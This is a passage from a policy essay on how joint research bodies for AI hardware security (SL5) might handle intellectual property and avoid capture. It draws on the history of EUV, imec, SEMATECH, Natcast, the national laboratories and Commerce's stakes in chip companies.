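Critics see this as a failure of American policy. Public laboratories did essential research, American companies had the rights to it, and the United States ended up depending on a foreign supplier for the most important machine in advanced chipmaking. The government approved both ASML's participation and its purchase of SVG, so it had two chances to insist on stronger conditions. Commerce's recent award to xLight for a new EUV light source is partly an attempt to regain a position in the technology.

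Supporters reply that the chipmakers paid for the research because they wanted EUV machines, and they got them. A license restricted to SVG might have produced no machine. The United States also kept some influence, because ASML makes important parts of its machines in Connecticut and California. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked exports of EUV machines to China.

The supporters have the better argument on licensing, since SVG had access to the technology and still could not compete. A toolmaker needed much more than the rights. But the critics are right that the partnership did little to make sure an American company could use the results. The chipmakers had no particular reason to care where their supplier was based, and the laboratories could not build a commercial toolmaker.

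The companies that paid for the research did not always benefit first. TSMC and Samsung, which had not belonged to EUV LLC, were using EUV in large-scale production several years before Intel, which had. Exclusive research rights do not reliably give a company a commercial lead when the technology takes 20 years to develop and the supplier also sells to its competitors.

A laboratory could make an exclusive license for the tamper sensor conditional on progress. The chipmaker might have to share the sensor unless it included it in its next design by tapeout. This condition would be more useful than a promise to manufacture in the United States if nobody had yet agreed to manufacture the sensor at all. A public sponsor that wanted an American supplier would have to pay for that separately, for example by promising to buy the first protected accelerators.

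### imec's tiers

Belgium's imec avoids choosing one ownership rule for everything. Companies pay to join a research program and send engineers to work in imec's laboratories. Imec then divides the results into three groups:

- Imec owns the general results and gives the program's partners non-exclusive licenses.
- Imec and a partner jointly own results to which that partner's engineers contributed.
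- A partner alone owns results that are specific to its products or depend on its confidential information.

Imec keeps rights to the general results, so it can use them in later programs and offer them to new partners. A company that joins late pays for access to earlier work, which reduces the advantage of waiting for others to take the risk. Early partners still help build a technology that their rivals can eventually license, but they can use it sooner and keep their own adaptations private.

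The results of the tamper sensor work would divide fairly naturally. Every partner could use the method of telling heat from drilling, which would be a general result. The chipmaker and the center could jointly own the version that works with the mesh, while the exact wire layout would remain the chipmaker's secret. The AI developer would keep its temperature records. Several companies could then protect their accelerators without the chipmaker having to reveal its layout.

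Shared equipment can undermine these divisions if it records what each company does. SEMATECH's manufacturing subsidiary published guidelines on this problem for chip factories. CIOL's *ISMI intros guidelines to protect semicon IP* reports that the guidelines covered processing recipes, production rates and diagnostic data in shared tools. A laboratory that tested several companies' tamper sensors would need similar rules, because the test machine's records could show where each sensor was.

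The partners would also argue over where a general result ends and a company's own product begins. Imec can settle such disputes partly because companies want access to its decades of patents and expertise, which gives them a reason to accept its terms. A new American security center would have much less to offer at first, but it could license relevant patents from the national laboratories and include access to those patents in its membership.

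## Who controls the research agenda

One group can control a joint research body for its own ends, leading it to study the wrong problems. This is usually called capture, and it can happen even in a body that starts quickly, guards its secrets and shares its results fairly. Capture is hard to prove because every research program rejects some projects, and people whose projects are rejected often think the process was unfair. The best evidence is a benefit to the controlling group that the body's public purpose did not require.

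The group that controls the research agenda might be the largest member companies, the political allies of an administration, or a contractor that has run a laboratory for decades. It might also be the government, if the government owns shares in the companies it funds.

### Cypress against SEMATECH

T.J. Rodgers ran Cypress Semiconductor, a young chipmaker that never joined SEMATECH. He testified against federal funding for the consortium in 1987 and was still attacking it 38 years later. In *Semiconductor Subsidies?* (Rodgers, 2025), he writes that the 14 member companies set the dues too high for Cypress to join.

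Rodgers's most serious complaint was about early access to equipment. When SEMATECH helped a supplier pay for a new machine, the contract barred the supplier from selling it to non-members for a year. Rodgers says he became suspicious when a supplier refused to show his engineers a machine. In Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), this was a wafer polisher in a back room at Westech, a toolmaker; in his 2025 article, it was an etching machine in a private room at a trade show. The details may have blurred over time, but the restriction was in SEMATECH's own contracts, which Rodgers read after they came out in a lawsuit over whether the consortium was a charity exempt from local taxes.

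SEMATECH's spokesman told Reason that members were paying $100 million for new technology and should get the first chance to use it. This is a reasonable answer to the free-rider problem. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) also thought members could gain a substantial commercial advantage. But half the money was public, and the year's delay hurt American competitors as well as Japanese ones. SEMATECH relaxed the rule in 1991 because, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), suppliers needed to compete worldwide. Members could still order and receive a new machine first, but the supplier could sell it to anyone once it was ready.

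Rodgers also accused SEMATECH of paying "kickbacks" to its members. In one project, Intel received a free $1.5 million machine, $700,000 to install it and $1.2 million to evaluate it, together worth 23 percent of its yearly dues. SEMATECH replied that only 4 to 5 percent of its $160 million in equipment contracts went back to members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991). That would be $6.4 million to $8 million. The figure probably leaves out the machines, because Reason reports that SEMATECH placed 14 lithography machines worth about $2 million each in four members' factories. These projects had a legitimate purpose, since new equipment had to be tested under realistic conditions, but only members got the machines.

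Rodgers ran a competitor, and a trade lawyer with foreign clients wrote Reason's article. GAO's interviews with executives of ten non-member chipmakers, including Cypress, are more neutral evidence. Most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year, and the companies had generally benefited slightly at most. Yet five of the ten thought SEMATECH was at least moderately improving the US industry's competitive position.

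Some members were unhappy too. Harris and LSI Logic told GAO they had not got the returns they expected, because they had joined for research on manufacturing methods and SEMATECH had switched to helping equipment suppliers. GAO lists LSI Logic and Micron as withdrawing in 1992, while Flamm and Wang count three departures that year. Moore told the National Research Council panel that essentially no new US companies ever joined.

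The evidence supports Rodgers's claim that large companies used a publicly funded consortium to get a head start on smaller American rivals, but it is much weaker for his claim of lasting harm. Cypress reached $2.8 billion in revenue in 2018, and Nvidia and Broadcom became the most valuable US chip companies without ever joining SEMATECH.

### Natcast's leaders

In the letter canceling Natcast's agreement, Lutnick accused the Biden administration of filling the organization with its allies. He wrote that officials had "handpicked" the committee that chose Natcast's board, and named three of the committee's five members. Jason Matheny had held several White House posts under Biden. Don Rosenberg was a partner at a venture capital firm whose companies had received at least $117 million in federal grants. Brenda Wilkerson, according to the letter, described herself as an advocate for social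 justice in technology.

Lutnick also wrote that most of Natcast's executives and "many" of its trustees had held positions at Commerce or on a committee that advised it. In its press release, the Commerce Department wrote "a few" trustees. Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, had been a leader of the advisory committee. Donna Dubinsky had been the commerce secretary's senior counselor for carrying out the CHIPS Act before signing Natcast's incorporation papers.

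Dubinsky's move is the most legitimate concern. An official who works on a program and then helps found the organization that will receive most of its money has an obvious conflict of interest, even if she makes every decision honestly. The other accusations are weaker. Rosenberg's position would matter if Natcast had funded his firm's companies, but the letter contains no such claim. Wilkerson's views are not a financial interest. Serving on an advisory committee is very different from being a political appointee, because the government sets up such committees to hear from industry.

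The best defense of Natcast is that few people know enough about chip research to run a national center, and the government had already asked many of them for advice. Hanford had spent decades at Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software. AI security is an even smaller field, and a new security center that excluded everyone with ties to a recent administration would lose some of its best candidates. Matheny, for example, was president of RAND when it published the report that introduced SL5.

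Natcast's defenders can also argue that the cancellation was political. The Justice Department objected that Commerce had no authority to create the corporation, and that objection would have applied no matter who was in charge. But Commerce later canceled SMART USA's award too, without claiming any such flaw. House Science Committee Democrats called that decision "arbitrary and capricious" and warned that few companies would want a partner that broke its commitments. The Democrats have partisan motives, but Commerce itself cited a change of priorities.

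AI companies have a more direct reason to worry about political control. After Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, which stopped Pentagon suppliers from using Claude. WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this illegal retaliation for its views on AI safety. Pentagon officials replied that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology. The label might have forced a Pentagon-sponsored SL5 center to exclude a leading AI developer in March 2026 for reasons unrelated to the center's security research.

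### Contractors that stay for decades

The organization that runs a government laboratory rarely changes. The three nuclear weapons laboratories are the most relevant to SL5:

| Laboratory | Long-term operator and start | New operating company | Original operator today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | University of California, 1943 | 2006, 2018 | Partner in the current company |
| Sandia | AT&T, 1949 | 1993, 2017 | No role |
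| Livermore | University of California, 1952 | 2007 | Partner in the current company |

These laboratories have changed operators five times in a combined 234 years, or about once every 47 years. Only the two changes at Sandia removed the previous operator entirely. Changes have become more common, with four of the five since 2006. Elsewhere, Iowa State University has run Ames National Laboratory since 1947, and Stanford has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962. Among the Pentagon's FFRDCs, MIT has run Lincoln Laboratory since 1951.

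A long-serving contractor can gain considerable influence over the agenda. Its staff know the equipment, propose many of the projects and advise the sponsor on what is feasible. If the sponsor has few experts of its own, it may be unable to tell a good proposal from one that mainly keeps an existing department busy. Conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs do not solve this, because they mostly cover outside interests rather than a contractor's wish to keep its own programs going.

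The contractors respond that they have stayed because they do good work. Research on nuclear weapons or tamper-resistant chips requires skills built up over years, which a new operator would have to preserve anyway. Most employees stay when the contractor changes, so a new company may make little difference to the research. Sponsors can also replace a contractor when they want to. In 1997, after a leak of radioactive tritium, the Energy Department dismissed the group of universities that had run Brookhaven National Laboratory for 50 years.

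Long tenure alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. But Brookhaven's operator lost its contract over safety, and the Los Alamos contract first went to competition after security and management failures. Sponsors seem much less likely to replace a contractor for choosing dull or outdated research, because that is harder to notice.

### The government as shareholder

The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda* counts more than 20 deals, worth over $50 billion in total, in which the Trump administration took stakes in companies. The Commerce Department owns part of at least nine companies, including Intel and GlobalFoundries. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs* reports that Commerce now bases the size of some factory awards partly on whether the company offers shares.

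The Commerce Department also oversees NIST, which is writing security guidance for AI data centers, and administers export controls on advanced chips. It can therefore fund a company, influence the standards for its products, decide where it may sell them, and profit when the company's share price rises.

Intel is an example of the conflict. It sells the host processors that control many AI accelerators, and these processors have protected areas that help keep data private. A NIST standard that followed SL5 and required accelerators to withstand a hijacked host would make those protected areas less valuable, while one that accepted protection by the host would help Intel. Based on the July 2026 value of Commerce's Intel shares, a 1 percent change in the share price would change the value of Commerce's stake by about $446 million, nearly as much as Commerce had spent on CHIPS research in four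 years.

Supporters of these deals argue that the country needs chip factories and critical minerals that private investors will not pay for. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This reduces its formal control, but it still has a financial interest in the company, and the president still has informal influence. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and backed off after Tan agreed to the deal.

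Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by The Cable, fears that companies will have less reason to compete on product quality, though no NIST standard is known to have favored a company because Commerce owned part of it. Intel shareholder Richard Paisner challenged the company's deal with Commerce in a Delaware state court in March 2026, and Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists a federal case that began on April 10. A ruling against the deal could limit Commerce's stakes, but until then a security laboratory would be more credible with a sponsor that owned no chip companies.

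### The same few companies in every role

In AI infrastructure, the same company could fund the research, supply the experts, sell the products and have to meet the resulting standard. Google, for example, could do all four, and it already has a vote on Caliptra. SEMATECH had a similar overlap. According to Reason, the Defense Science Board panel that recommended federal funding for the consortium included representatives of companies that later joined it.

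This could distort the research even if everyone acted in good faith. An engineer on loan from a chip designer knows that designer's products best and will naturally suggest tests that suit those products. The company might support research on rack shielding, which somebody else has to build, but see less urgency in testing whether its own accelerators leak secrets.

Excluding these companies would be worse, because nobody else has the necessary knowledge. GAO concluded that in consortia meant to improve an industry's competitive position, industry should lead and pay at least half the costs, since companies know their own needs. The argument for industry control is weaker for SL5 research, which is also supposed to protect the public from harms that do not hurt the companies' profits.

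### How a standard shuts out smaller rivals

A security standard can hurt small companies even if it applies equally to every company. Suppose meeting SL5 costs any developer $100 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5 percent of it, while one with $400 million would spend 25 percent. If government customers required SL5, the smaller company might have to give up that market.

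Companies that help write a standard also learn its requirements early. A chip designer on the committee can add a required feature before tapeout, while a competitor that first reads about it in the published standard may have to wait for its next chip. The problem is worse if the standard requires a particular design. A rule that every accelerator must contain Caliptra would force a company with an equally secure alternative to redesign its chip, even though Caliptra is free.

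Start-ups that rent their computing power cannot add shielding or guards to someone else's building, so they would need a cloud provider that already met the standard. That provider might well be Google or Amazon, which sell competing models.

Standards can help small companies too. Before SEMATECH, each chipmaker tended to ask for its own version of a machine. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) describes how the toolmaker Silicon Valley Group tried to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single product. A SEMATECH team ranked them, the top ten became the standard system, and development took nine months less.

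Exempting small AI developers would also be dangerous, because thieves would steal from them instead. A better approach is to specify what a system must withstand and let companies choose how to meet that requirement. Testers would then need to judge unfamiliar designs, which is slower and more expensive than checking for a listed component. A public laboratory could offer the tests to small companies at a reduced price.

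### Safeguards and their records

SEMATECH gave each member company one vote on its board, however much it paid, and capped dues partly so that large members could not dominate. This gave smaller members a fair say, but Harris and LSI Logic were still dissatisfied when the majority wanted something else. The rule also did not help companies outside the membership. The consortium's 138 associated suppliers shared a single vote, and DARPA had none. Caliptra's three-quarters rule likewise protects only its four voting companies, and only from each other. An SL5 body would need to give votes to small developers and to public representatives with no products to sell.

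Independent technical review has worked when the reviewers had some power. In 1988 SEMATECH planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally. DARPA's experts doubted the plan, and before releasing the money they got SEMATECH to commit at least 20 percent to outside research. They were right to, since outside research had grown to 48 percent of the budget by 1991. DARPA evidently had more influence before it paid than later, when it attended board meetings without a vote. The federal advisory council was less useful at first, because it had no industry members and had never met when GAO checked in 1989. A sponsor should therefore name the reviewers before the first payment and make later payments depend on their reports.

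Published budgets helped only partly. GAO reported that SEMATECH spent $990 million from 1988 to 1992, including $145 million on lithography, most of it with two suppliers. These totals did not reveal the one-year sales restriction, which Rodgers found only because of the tax lawsuit. When *Reason* requested the audited accounts under the Freedom of Information Act, officials refused, saying SEMATECH was a contractor, not an agency. The audits also had gaps. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992) says SEMATECH did not disclose payments to its chief operating officer after he left, although GAO had suggested it should. An AI security body could publish each award's recipient, amount and any exclusive rights, while keeping the technical details secret.

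Staff rotation has helped spread knowledge but has a poor record of preventing capture. About 60 percent of SEMATECH's technical staff came from member companies, usually for two years. GAO interviewed 19 returning engineers, and 14 called the experience valuable or very valuable. But an engineer who expects to return to Intel has little reason to support a project that would embarrass the company. Rotation would be fairer if the government paid for engineers from small companies and universities to take part, and if nobody could choose or judge a test of their own employer's product.

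Competition for operating contracts can remove a contractor that performs badly, but the weapons laboratories' history suggests that it does little to change the research. It also takes managers' time and may distract them from the work. A sponsor could instead open individual projects to competition. In 1992, DARPA proposed replacing SEMATECH's guaranteed funding with $80 million a year for the best proposals from SEMATECH, universities or individual companies. SEMATECH officials objected that this would favor research with no practical use for ten years. For SL5, it might work best to give the laboratory steady funding and open part of its research to competition.

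Expiry dates on federal support have worked better than SEMATECH's critics expected. Reason predicted in 1992 that the "temporary" support would be almost impossible to end, but the industry gave it up within a few years. Congress had extended the support once without setting any criteria for when it should stop. SEMATECH officials suggested continuing it until one of the largest members withdrew because it was no longer benefiting enough, a test that the departures of LSI Logic and Micron would probably not have met.

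An SL5 program could set the criteria for renewing its funding at the start. For example, a sponsor might renew the funding after five years only if the laboratory had tested products from several competing companies, published its failures where secrecy allowed, and produced at least one protection in use at companies outside the founding group.
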